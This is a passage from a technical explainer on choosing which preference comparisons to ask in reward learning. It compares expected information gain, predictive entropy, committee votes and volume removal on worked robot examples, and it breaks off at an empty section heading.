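# Mutual information and entropy criteria for choosing preference comparisons

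## Comparisons, noisy choices and beliefs about a reward

Preference-based reward learning finds out what a person wants by recording which of several options they pick. The learner, a computer program, assumes that the person's choices reflect a hidden numerical score, the reward, and tries to recover that score from the choices. Roboticists use the method to fit a robot's driving or reaching to its user. Chatbot developers use it on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

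Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are often worse. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that people cannot reliably score a single robot movement, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate a good one on a machine with many joints. Saying which of two movements looks better is easier. But every comparison takes someone's time, so it matters which ones the learner asks for. An acquisition criterion scores candidate questions so that the learner can ask the highest-scoring one. One family of criteria uses mutual information, which measures how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. To compute it, the learner needs a reward with unknown parameters, a model of how people choose, and a probability distribution over the parameters.

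### The reward and the query loop

Take a household robot that carries plates, an example from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*. How fast should it move, and how far should it stay from obstacles? The designer can measure speed and clearance for any movement, and these measurements are the movement's features. The reward is then a weighted sum of them:

R(option) = θ · φ(option)

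Here φ is the list of features, which the designer supplies, and θ is the list of weights, one per feature. The weights differ from person to person, and the learner has to infer them. In a large reward model, nobody writes down the features and θ stands for a neural network's parameters, but the same reasoning applies.

A query shows the person two or more options and asks which they prefer. With two options, what matters is the gap, the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second:

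Δ(θ) = R(first) − R(second) = θ · (φ(first) − φ(second))

The gap depends on θ, so the same query can have a different gap under each hypothesis about the person. Suppose the first movement is one unit faster than the second and passes one unit closer to the glassware. The gap is then +1 for a person who cares only about speed, with θ = (1, 0), and −1 for a person who cares only about clearance, with θ = (0, 1).

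The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ before any answers. It picks a query Q, the person gives an answer y, and the learner updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y, Q) ∝ p(y | Q, θ) × p(θ)

Each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the answer. The resulting posterior is the prior for the next round.

In the plate example, suppose the learner starts at 50:50 between the two kinds of person. Under a choice model described below, a person has a 73% chance of picking the first option if the gap is +1 and a 27% chance if it is −1. If the person picks the faster movement, the posterior moves to 73:27 in favour of the speed-lover. The same answer on another pair with the same gaps moves it to 88:12, while the opposite answer returns it to 50:50.

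Ideally the learner would plan the whole sequence of questions in advance, but Bıyık and colleagues note that this is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general), so they greedily choose the best query at each step. The posterior over a list of weights rarely has a simple formula, so Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh draw sample values of θ from it and average over them. Much other work on reward learning keeps only the single best-fitting θ. That is enough for training, but it gives no measure of the learner's uncertainty, which an information criterion requires.

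### How people choose

Bayes' rule requires p(y | Q, θ), the probability that a person with weights θ gives answer y to Q. If people never erred, each answer would eliminate every θ that ranked the two options the other way. Learning would be efficient, but one mistaken answer would permanently rule out the true θ. Most methods therefore assume that people choose noisily, and more noisily when the options are close in reward.

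The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its older form, each item has a positive worth π, and item i beats item j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). If the reward is the logarithm of the worth, this ratio becomes the formula above.

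A more general version adds a multiplier β, the rationality, and allows any number of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this Boltzmann-rational model to describe many kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), which for two options gives

P(first | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

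At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the better option, and each answer approaches the yes-or-no constraint described above. Jeon and colleagues also offer an interpretation of β. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. The model that assumes the least beyond this (the one with maximum entropy, a term defined below) is the Boltzmann model, and a wider margin means a lower β.

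The older rival comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 supposed that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation σ, then

P(first | θ) = Φ(Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians call this the probit or Thurstone–Mosteller model. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, build their preference learner on it.

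*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents random-utility models, in which people maximise a randomly disturbed value, as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. This contrast is a bit too sharp, because Hamilton and colleagues show that Thurstone's recipe yields Bradley–Terry exactly if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the bell-like but lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry therefore differ in the shape of the error, but can share the same account of where errors come from.

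This table gives the chance of choosing the first option at four gaps. The probit column uses a noise level of √2 σ = 1.7, which makes the two curves match closely.

| Gap Δ | Bradley–Terry (β = 1) | Probit (√2 σ = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The columns never differ by more than a percentage point, which fits Hamilton and colleagues' remark that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The relative difference is larger in the tails. At a gap of 6, the probability of choosing the worse option is about 1 in 400 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 4,800 under this probit curve. A single choice of a clearly worse option therefore shifts a probit learner's beliefs much further than a Bradley–Terry learner's.

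The usual argument for the logistic shape is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that this condition, with some others, forces the Boltzmann form, but only when there are three or more options. With two, any increasing function of the reward gap satisfies it. Singling out Bradley–Terry from pairwise choices requires a stronger condition, and Hamilton and colleagues give one due to the statistician I. J. Good, that odds should multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Whether real people's choices satisfy this is an empirical question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises a broader concern, that the standard model treats every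 departure from the reward as uniform random noise and so cannot represent systematic bias.

All these two-option formulas use θ only through Δ. Adding a constant to every reward changes no gap, so choices cannot reveal where zero lies. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves each probability unchanged, so choices cannot determine the scale of the rewards separately from β. Houlsby and colleagues use this freedom to set √2 σ to 1 without loss of generality. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh leave β out and restrict the weight vector to length at most 1, because a vector and any positive multiple of it rank every pair the same way. Under the noisy model, a longer vector in the same direction still makes the higher-reward option more likely to be chosen, so the vector's length partly replaces β in their set-up.

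### Entropy and mutual information

What remains is a measure of uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked for one that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when one choice is broken into successive smaller ones. Up to a choice of unit, only one formula qualifies, the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

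Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 62:38 coin 0.96 bits and a 95:5 coin 0.29 bits, while an outcome known for certain has an entropy of zero. A coin has to be quite lopsided before its entropy drops much. The entropy of n outcomes is highest, at log₂ n bits, when all are equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, averaged over the values X might take. Mutual information is the difference:

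I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. For example, suppose the result of a fair coin flip is sent over a telephone line that swaps heads and tails 11% of the time. The listener has 1 bit of uncertainty about the flip before the call and about 0.5 bits after it, so the mutual information between the flip and the message is about 0.5 bits.

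Mutual information is never negative, so an answer cannot make the learner less sure on average, but a particular answer can. In the plate example, the second answer contradicted the first and moved the belief from 73:27 back to 50:50, which raised its entropy from 0.84 bits to 1 bit.

When X is θ and Y is the person's answer, mutual information is the expected information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about θ from asking. It cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible answers.

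Under that limit, telling apart 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes at least ten comparisons even if the person never errs, because it requires log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10, bits. If the person errs 11% of the time whatever the question, each answer provides at most half a bit and the minimum doubles to twenty. A learner that chooses comparisons badly can need far more, since an answer it could have predicted with certainty provides no information and takes the person just as much time. Slides from Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put the possible saving from well-chosen comparisons at 80% of annotation cost. They cite no experiment for the figure, so it is better read as a hoped-for saving than a measured one.

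### Five example queries

A small version of the plate-carrying robot example is enough to compare criteria by hand. The person cares either only about speed (θ1) or only about clearance (θ2). The learner gives these hypotheses equal probability, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Each query's two gaps are the first option's advantage in speed under θ1 and its advantage in clearance under θ2. Rationality is fixed at β = 1.

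| Query | Gap under θ1 | Gap under θ2 | P(first), θ1 | P(first), θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Q2 | +3 | −3 | 95% | 5% |
| Q3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Q4 | +3 | +3 | 95% | 95% |
| Q5 | +0.5 | +3 | 62% | 95% |

In Q1 the two movements match on both features. In Q2 one is much faster and the other is much safer, and Q3 has the same trade-off with smaller differences. In Q4 the first movement is far better on both features. In Q5 the first movement is a little faster and much safer, so both kinds of person tend to prefer it, one of them only slightly.

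## Expected information gain computed from parameters and from answers

The expected information gain gives each of the five queries a score, and there are two ways to calculate it. One calculates how each possible answer would change the learner's beliefs about θ. The other uses only how predictable the answer is. Both give the same number, but for most learners only the second is practical.

### Lindley's measure

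Expected information gain comes from the design of scientific experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to measure how much an experiment is expected to add to the experimenter's knowledge, represented as a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. He was concerned with experiments meant to learn about the world, not to reach a decision. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* restates his proposal by defining the utility of an outcome as the negative entropy of the posterior it produces, so the best experiment has the highest expected utility. The prior entropy is the same for every experiment, so maximising expected utility also maximises the expected reduction in entropy.

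MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, used the measure to choose data points for a model that interpolates between measurements. He noted that the best experiment under this measure does not depend on later tests run on the data or on the losses from any decision. He also warned that the approach assumes the true hypothesis is among those considered, which he thought might be its main weakness. Paninski (2005) listed uses in statistics, computer vision and machine learning.

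*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, notes that Lindley's original rationale for seeking low entropy had no basis in decision theory and that Bernardo supplied one in 1979. Suppose the learner must state a probability for every value of θ and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) recounts that under this rule the value of an experiment is exactly Lindley's expected information gain. In the plate example, the learner starts by giving each kind of person 50%, which scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 whichever is true. A question with an expected information gain of 0.13 bits raises the expected score to −0.87. The rule rewards accuracy about all of θ, including parts that may never affect what the robot does.

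### From entropy over θ to entropy over answers

Write p(θ) for the learner's current posterior, with all past answers already in it, and leave the query out of the notation. The definition is

EIG = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y) H(θ | y)

Here H(θ | y) is the entropy of the posterior after a particular answer y, and p(y) is the probability the learner assigns to that answer, which is the average of p(y | θ) over the current posterior.

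The first step rewrites both entropies as averages over pairs (θ, y), where θ comes from the posterior and y from the choice model for that θ. H(θ) is the average of −log₂ p(θ), and the expected remaining entropy is the average of −log₂ p(θ | y). Subtracting one from the other gives

EIG = E[ log₂ ( p(θ | y) / p(θ) ) ]

The second step uses Bayes' rule, p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y). Dividing both sides by p(θ) shows that the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(y | θ) / p(y). This is the only substantive move in the derivation, and it removes the posterior over θ from the expression:

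EIG = E[ log₂ ( p(y | θ) / p(y) ) ]

Splitting the logarithm then gives

EIG = H(y) − E_θ[ H(y | θ) ]

H(y) is the predictive entropy, the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The term after the minus sign is the expected answer noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew θ. Houlsby and colleagues named this version of the objective BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It scores a query highly when the learner cannot predict the answer but each value of θ predicts it confidently, so different values of θ must predict different choices.

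### Q5 worked both ways

In Q5, someone who prefers speed picks the first option 62% of the time, and someone who prefers clearance picks it 95% of the time. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the predicted probability of the first option is 78.8%.

The calculation from the parameters updates the belief once for each possible answer:

| Answer | Probability | Posterior, speed : clearance | Entropy left over θ |
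|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78.8% | 39.5 : 60.5 | 0.968 bits |
| Second | 21.2% | 88.8 : 11.2 | 0.505 bits |

The average entropy left is 0.788 × 0.968 + 0.212 × 0.505 = 0.870 bits. The learner started with 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.130 bits.

The calculation from the answers does not use the posterior over θ after an answer. The predicted answer probabilities are 78.8% and 21.2%, so the predictive entropy is 0.746 bits. A speed-lover's choice has an entropy of 0.956 bits and a clearance-lover's 0.275 bits, so the expected answer noise is their average, 0.616 bits. The expected information gain is again 0.746 − 0.616 = 0.130 bits.

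More than four-fifths of the learner's uncertainty about this answer is therefore noise that would remain even if the learner knew θ exactly. The table also shows that the gain comes mostly from the answer "second", which occurs about one time in five and removes half of the uncertainty about θ. The answer "first" barely changes the learner's belief.

These are drops in entropy, which is only one reasonable way to measure what the learner got from a single answer. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) observes that a Bayesian may find the average "not completely reassuring", because the learner ends up with one particular posterior, which may be less certain than the prior. The contradictory second answer in the plate example made the learner less certain, but the learner surely found something out from it. *Computing Entropies With Nested Sampling* (2017) equivalently defines mutual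 information as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which fits this intuition because the divergence measures how far a belief has moved and is never negative.

| Belief after one answer was 73:27; next answer | Probability | Fall in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees (moves to 88:12) | 61% | +0.31 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Contradicts (moves to 50:50) | 39% | −0.16 bits | 0.17 bits |
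| Average | | 0.127 bits | 0.127 bits |

The two measures differ on which answer was more informative, but their averages are equal. Since the learner has to choose the question before it receives the answer, this difference never affects the choice.

### Why learners calculate from the answers

Both calculations take a minute by hand when there are two hypotheses. Houlsby and colleagues identify two obstacles to calculating expected information gain from the parameters when θ is realistic.

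The entropy of the posterior over θ is hard to compute. With six weights and ten grid points for each, a grid over θ has a million cells, and each additional weight multiplies that number by ten. Sampling avoids the grid, but entropy estimates from samples are known to be prone to bias. Houlsby and colleagues treat the reward as an unknown function instead of a list of weights, so their θ has infinitely many dimensions and its entropy is not well defined.

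The other obstacle to calculating from the parameters is that the learner has to work out a new posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. In the 2019 study that supplied the plate example, Erdem Bıyık's group searched among 500,000 randomly generated pairs. With two possible answers per pair, calculating from the parameters would require a million hypothetical posteriors to pick one question. Calculating from the answers requires only the current posterior and the entropies of binary answers.

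This is convenient because a comparison has only two possible answers, so the learner can sum over them exactly. In a general experiment, the data might be a long list of measurements, and *Computing Entropies With Nested Sampling* identifies p(y) as the difficult part, since the experimenter must estimate it for many possible datasets.

The two calculations also give different results once the learner approximates its posterior. The Informative Vector Machine, an earlier method that Houlsby and colleagues compare with BALD, measures how the entropy of the approximate posterior changes when it adds a data point. Each new approximation introduces error, and some of the apparent fall in entropy can come from that error rather than from the data. BALD approximates the posterior once, before considering any candidate, and doesn't need to approximate the posterior that would follow each one.

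### When θ is continuous

In practice, reward weights are continuous, so the sums in the definition become integrals. The entropy of a continuous variable, called differential entropy, is −∫ p log₂ p. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has a differential entropy of log₂ w. Unlike the entropy of a list of hypotheses, this is negative when w is below 1 and changes when the units change, for example from metres to centimetres.

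A change of units adds the same constant to the entropy before and after the answer, so it cancels. A nonlinear change of variable can add different amounts before and after, so its effect does not cancel as easily. Suppose the unknown is the speed at which a person wants the robot to move, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Two learners ask whether it is above or below 5, and the person answers without error. One learner tracks the speed, and the other tracks its square, which is proportional to the energy of a collision.

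| Quantity tracked | Fall in entropy if "below 5" | Fall if "above 5" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Speed squared | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

For the square, "below 5" shrinks the range from 0–100 to 0–25. The distribution keeps its shape at a quarter of the scale, so its entropy falls by 2 bits. "Above 5" narrows the range to 25–100 but spreads the probability within it more evenly, and the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the entropy unchanged. The fall in entropy after a given answer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of variable. The average fall does not, because the formula from the answers uses p(y | θ), the probability that a particular person gives a particular answer, which stays the same however the learner labels that person.

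So a designer can rank queries by expected information gain without worrying about the parametrisation. But a statement that the posterior "has 3.2 bits of entropy left" is meaningful only if it also specifies the variable.

### Averaging over posterior samples

Bıyık and colleagues compute the gain from M values of θ drawn from the posterior. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. Writing the samples as θ₁ to θ_M, their formula is equivalent to

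EIG ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_m p(y | θ_m) log₂ ( p(y | θ_m) / p̂(y) )

where p̂(y) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | θ_m) is the average prediction of the samples. For each candidate, the learner works out the gap under every sample, turns the gaps into choice probabilities and averages them. The same samples serve for every candidate, and the learner draws a fresh set only after the person has answered.

If the two samples are the speed-lover and the clearance-lover, Q5 has four terms:

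| Answer | Speed-lover | Clearance-lover |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.211 | +0.262 |
| Second | +0.313 | −0.103 |

The terms add up to 0.261, and half of that is 0.130. The largest term comes from a speed-lover choosing the second option, which a clearance-lover would hardly ever do. A term is negative when the person gives an answer that is less likely under their own θ than the learner expected, and such an answer moves the learner's belief away from the true θ.

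The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior and works with any choice model that gives a probability for each answer. Its error comes from the sampling. With 100 independent samples, the estimate for Q5 is typically off by about 0.003 bits. It is also about 0.001 bits too low on average because entropy is concave, so an error in p̂(y) in one direction lowers H(y) by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. In practice the samples come from a random walk, whose successive steps are correlated, so the errors are larger for the same M. Many of the half a million candidates will have gains that differ by less than this error, so the learner may not pick the best one, but the one it picks will have almost the same gain.

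### A closed form for Gaussian gaps

Houlsby and colleagues avoid sampling by assuming that the person chooses according to the probit model and that the learner's belief about the gap is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance s². Units are chosen so that the noise √2 σ equals 1. In the plate example, the belief about the gap would be Gaussian if the belief about the weights were, because the gap is a weighted sum of them. For a reward of unknown shape, they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. The gap between two options is the difference of two such values, so it is also Gaussian.

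The predictive entropy then has an exact formula. Averaging a probit curve over a Gaussian gives another probit curve with more noise, so the chance of the first answer is Φ(μ / √(s² + 1)). The expected answer noise has no such formula. Plotted against the gap, however, the entropy of a probit choice looks very much like a bell curve, so Houlsby and colleagues replace it with a true one, exp(−Δ² / (π ln 2)), whose average over a Gaussian is standard. The score becomes

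EIG ≈ h( Φ( μ / √(s² + 1) ) ) − C / √(s² + C²) × exp( −μ² / (2(s² + C²)) )

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with probability p and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04. Each candidate needs only two numbers, μ and s². The expression is also smooth, so a learner that can design its own options can follow the slope to a better query and need not choose from a fixed list.

Q5 gives a rough check of the formula. Its gap has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.25 under the 50:50 belief. Dividing both by 1.7, the noise level that matches the probit curve to Bradley–Terry, gives about 1.03 and 0.74. The formula then yields 0.73 − 0.59, or about 0.14 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.130. Most of the discrepancy is expected, because the formula replaces two equally likely hypotheses with a bell curve of the same mean and spread.

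Houlsby and colleagues report a worst-case error of 0.27% for the bell-curve substitution, an absolute error of 0.0027 bits. It occurs when the learner already knows that the gap is about 2.05. The true gain there is zero, but the formula returns slightly less than zero. This error matters only if all the remaining candidates would provide almost no information.

They also measured the loss on a classification dataset called *cancer*. They used the approximate score to choose a data point, then measured how much less information it carried than the best point, with extensive random sampling as the reference. The bell-curve substitution alone lost 0.16%. Replacing the true posterior with a Gaussian lost far more. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to the contribution of each answer in turn and repeats until the fits settle, lost about 7.5%. The Laplace approximation, which places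 a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and matches its curvature there, lost about 41%. This is a single dataset that does not involve preferences, but it suggests that designers should worry about the posterior approximation rather than the bell-curve substitution.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, nonetheless chose the Laplace approximation for a robot that learns mini-golf, because it is faster. Their version of the closed form makes explicit that s² is the variance of the gap:

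s² = Var(first) + Var(second) − 2 Cov(first, second)

A learner can be very unsure of two options' rewards and still be quite sure of the difference between them if the options are so alike that their rewards rise and fall together. The formula, as printed, is inconsistent because it gives the noise a standard deviation of √2 σ in the predictive entropy but σ in the expected answer noise. A query whose reward gap is known to be √2 σ then scores 0.23 bits, although its answer can teach the learner nothing. Using √2 σ in both places makes this score zero. Their check that a pair of identical options scores zero does not reveal the error because the gap there has zero mean and zero variance.

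### Bounds and one-step selection

A two-option query has zero expected information gain, the minimum, exactly when every θ the learner considers possible gives the same probability of choosing the first option, as in Q1 and Q4. It reaches the maximum of one bit only if the learner considers both answers equally likely and each possible θ determines the answer. Noisy choice prevents this at any finite gap between the options, though Q2 comes fairly close. When θ takes a finite number of values, the gain also cannot exceed the learner's remaining entropy over θ, so the possible gain shrinks as that entropy approaches zero.

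These calculations score a single question, and a greedy learner does not consider which later questions the answer might make useful. Greedy selection still works tolerably well because the answers to different questions are independent given θ, so two questions together never provide more information about θ than the sum of what each provides alone. In particular, two questions that are useless separately are also useless as a pair.

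In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues use this property to prove that, with a finite set of candidates and no sampling error, greedy selection gains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the optimal sequence if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. That fraction is 63% with the same number of questions and 95% with three times as many.

The proof uses a theorem about choosing a fixed set, so it compares the greedy learner with the best list of questions written in advance. A planner that chose later questions based on earlier answers could do better than any such list, and the proof does not bound how much better, because an unexpected answer can raise the value of the next question. When the belief is 73:27, repeating a query with gaps of +1 and −1 has an expected information gain of 0.127 bits. If the answer contradicts the belief and returns it to 50:50, the same query then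 has an expected gain of 0.160 bits.

The same gap in the argument affects their stopping rule. They subtract a cost, such as the person's time, from each query's information gain and prove that the learner should stop as soon as no query has a positive balance. Suppose the query in the last example is the only one available and costs 0.13 bits. At 73:27 the balance is −0.003, so under the rule the learner stops. But a learner that asks once, and asks again only if the answer contradicts its belief, has a net gain of about 0.009 bits on average. The difference is tiny and the rule is a sensible default, but it is optimal only compared with plans that do not adapt to the person's answers.

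## Criteria that ignore the noise in the answer

Several simpler criteria skip BALD's subtraction of the expected answer noise or replace it with a cruder term. They are easy to compute, and on many problems they do nearly as well as BALD.

The table gives the scores of four queries on each criterion. The learner considers two values of θ equally likely, and the first column shows the probability of choosing the first option under each value.

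| P(first) under the two hypotheses | Expected information gain (bits) | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Vote entropy (bits) | Spread of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0.214 | 0.934 | 0.455 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 90% and 99% | 0.032 | 0.307 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 52% and 62% | 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 49% and 51% | 0.0003 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.010 |

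The rows are ordered from the most informative query to the least. Predictive entropy and volume removal both give their highest score to the query in the bottom row, whose answer would teach the learner almost nothing.

### Predictive entropy

Dropping the expected answer noise altogether leaves

score = H(y) = h(p̄)

where p̄ is the probability of the first option averaged over the posterior, and h(p̄) is the entropy of a coin with that probability. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty sampling, and statisticians call it maximum entropy sampling. With two options, the learner simply asks the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50.

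Houlsby and colleagues note that statisticians proposed the rule for regression with constant noise, where it is correct. Suppose a learner can measure some quantity at any point it likes. Its belief about the true value at a point has variance s², and the instrument adds Gaussian error with variance σ². Then

EIG = ½ log₂(2πe(s² + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²)

The term after the minus sign is the same at every point, so dropping it does not change the ranking, and the learner still measures where s² is largest. The same argument would work for preferences if people picked the worse option at a constant rate, say 11%, on every query. It also works if people never err, because the noise is then always zero.

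Real choices probably meet neither condition, and the usual choice models assume they don't. Under Bradley–Terry, the answer noise is 1 bit at a gap of 0, 0.84 bits at a gap of 1 and 0.28 bits at a gap of 3. Predictive entropy is equally high whether the hypotheses confidently predict opposite answers or all give each answer a 50% chance.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The robot could ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, or between 2.5 and 7.5. Each question splits the possibilities in half, so the predicted answer is 50:50 and the predictive entropy is exactly 1 bit. If the person loses one unit of reward for each metre per second away from their preferred speed, the expected information gain is about 0.007 bits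 for the first question and about 0.74 bits for the second.

The problem gets worse as the posterior narrows, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty about an answer then comes from the person's own noise. The highest-scoring pair is then the one the person finds hardest to tell apart, and asking about it again barely lowers its score. Houlsby and colleagues mention demonstrations of this in classification, where the learner keeps asking for labels of points close to the boundary between two classes.

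### Committee votes and ensemble spread

A learner can also score a comparison by how much its hypotheses disagree about it. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, draws several values of θ that fit the answers so far, and each value votes for the option it ranks higher. If v is the share of votes for the first option, the score is h(v), which is highest when the vote is evenly split.

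The vote criterion scores each question as though the person never errs. For such a person, it equals the expected information gain, because each value of θ predicts the answer with certainty. The share of votes is then the predicted probability, and there is no noise to subtract.

When the chooser is noisy, the vote can overrate or underrate a query. Hypotheses that predict 49% and 51% split the vote as evenly as hypotheses that predict 5% and 95%. Hypotheses that predict 90% and 99% vote the same way, so the query scores zero, although its answer carries more than four times as much information as the answer to the 52% and 62% query. Houlsby and colleagues attribute the problem to the vote discarding each member's confidence. They add that BALD with sampled values of θ is also a form of query by committee, but it measures disagreement probabilistically instead of by vote.

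Committee votes have one advantage over predictive entropy. When the learner is sure that the person slightly prefers one option to another, the predicted answer may still be close to 50:50, so predictive entropy remains high. But the committee members all vote for the same option, so the learner moves on to other comparisons.

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, makes it possible to keep the confidence. Each member predicts a probability p_m for the first option, and the score is the standard deviation of these probabilities:

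score = √( (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)² )

Unlike predictive entropy, this score does take out the noise. For an answer with two possible values, the variance splits as follows:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of the p_m

The left side is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer, and the first term on the right is the average noise that the members predict. Subtracting that noise leaves the variance of the members' probabilities. This is BALD with variance in place of entropy, so it is zero when every member gives each answer a probability of one half.

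The spread leaves out the scale. When the members nearly agree, the expected information gain is approximately

EIG ≈ variance of the p_m / (2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄))

The denominator is small when p̄ is close to 0 or 1, so the same spread gives more information there. The members' probabilities differ by 9 percentage points for the 90% and 99% query and by 10 points for the 52% and 62% query, so ranking by spread puts the 52% and 62% query slightly higher. But for the 90% and 99% query, one member expects the person to pick the second option one time in ten and the other expects one time in a hundred, so seeing that choice even once would be strong evidence for the 90% member. A learner that ranks by spread will undervalue questions with a fairly predictable answer.

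### Volume removal

Volume removal measures the probability mass over θ that an answer is expected to remove. Sadigh and colleagues introduced it for learning robot rewards from comparisons in 2017, and it became the usual choice in that field. Before rescaling, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each θ by p(y | θ), the probability it gave to the answer. The total weight that remains after answer y is the average of these probabilities, p(y), so the answer removes 1 − p(y). Averaging over the possible answers gives

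score = Σ_y p(y)(1 − p(y)) = 1 − Σ_y p(y)²

The volume removal score has no term for answer noise. With two options the score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which increases with h(p̄), so volume removal ranks pairwise queries in the same order as predictive entropy. With more options the two criteria can disagree. For example, predicted answer probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have a higher volume removal score than 70%, 15% and 15%, but lower entropy. Both criteria are highest when all the answers are equally likely.

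Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best possible query under this criterion is one that shows the same option K times. Let p(y) be the predicted probability of each of the K answers. Since these add up to 1,

Σ_y (p(y) − 1/K)² = Σ_y p(y)² − 1/K

The left side cannot be negative, so Σ_y p(y)² is at least 1/K and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. If the options are identical, every θ predicts each answer with probability 1/K, so the score is exactly 1 − 1/K and no query can score higher.

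The same query minimizes expected information gain. Its answers have the same probabilities under every θ, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

When the two options are identical, either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 restores their previous values. Volume removal measures the mass lost before rescaling, so eliminating hypotheses that hold half of the mass scores the same as halving the weight of every hypothesis. This problem doesn't arise if the person never errs, because each answer then either leaves a hypothesis at full weight or eliminates it.

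Their second example shows that volume removal has other global optima that are much more useful. In query A, every θ gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. In query B, half the values of θ make the first answer nearly certain, and the other half make the second nearly certain. The answer to B would nearly settle which half contains the true θ, while the answer to A would reveal nothing about θ. The predicted answer is 50:50 for both queries, so both have the maximum volume removal of one half and the same predictive entropy. They differ only in the answer noise, which is 1 bit for A and almost zero for B.

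The printed proof of the theorem averages the square of each hypothesis's probability, whereas the formula for choosing queries, which this example uses, squares the average. The theorem holds either way, but if the learner averaged the squares, query B would score almost zero and would no longer tie with query A.

The theorem also undermines the guarantee from Sadigh's group that a greedy learner removes close to as much volume as the best possible sequence of queries. A learner that always asked about two identical options would remove half of the remaining mass each time, the most any sequence can achieve, but its posterior would never change.

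Bıyık and colleagues attribute the practical success of volume removal to the imperfect search for queries. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser usually stops at one of them instead of finding the useless global maximum. This suggests that a better optimiser would make the learner worse. Even when the search avoids identical options, it tends to find similar ones. In *APReL*, a software library for preference-based reward learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh report that volume removal often presents pairs of very similar movements. They describe a remedy by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), which picks two plausible values of θ that disagree strongly and shows the best movement under each. This keeps the options distinct, but it works only for pairs and bases each question on just two hypotheses.

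### The noisy block

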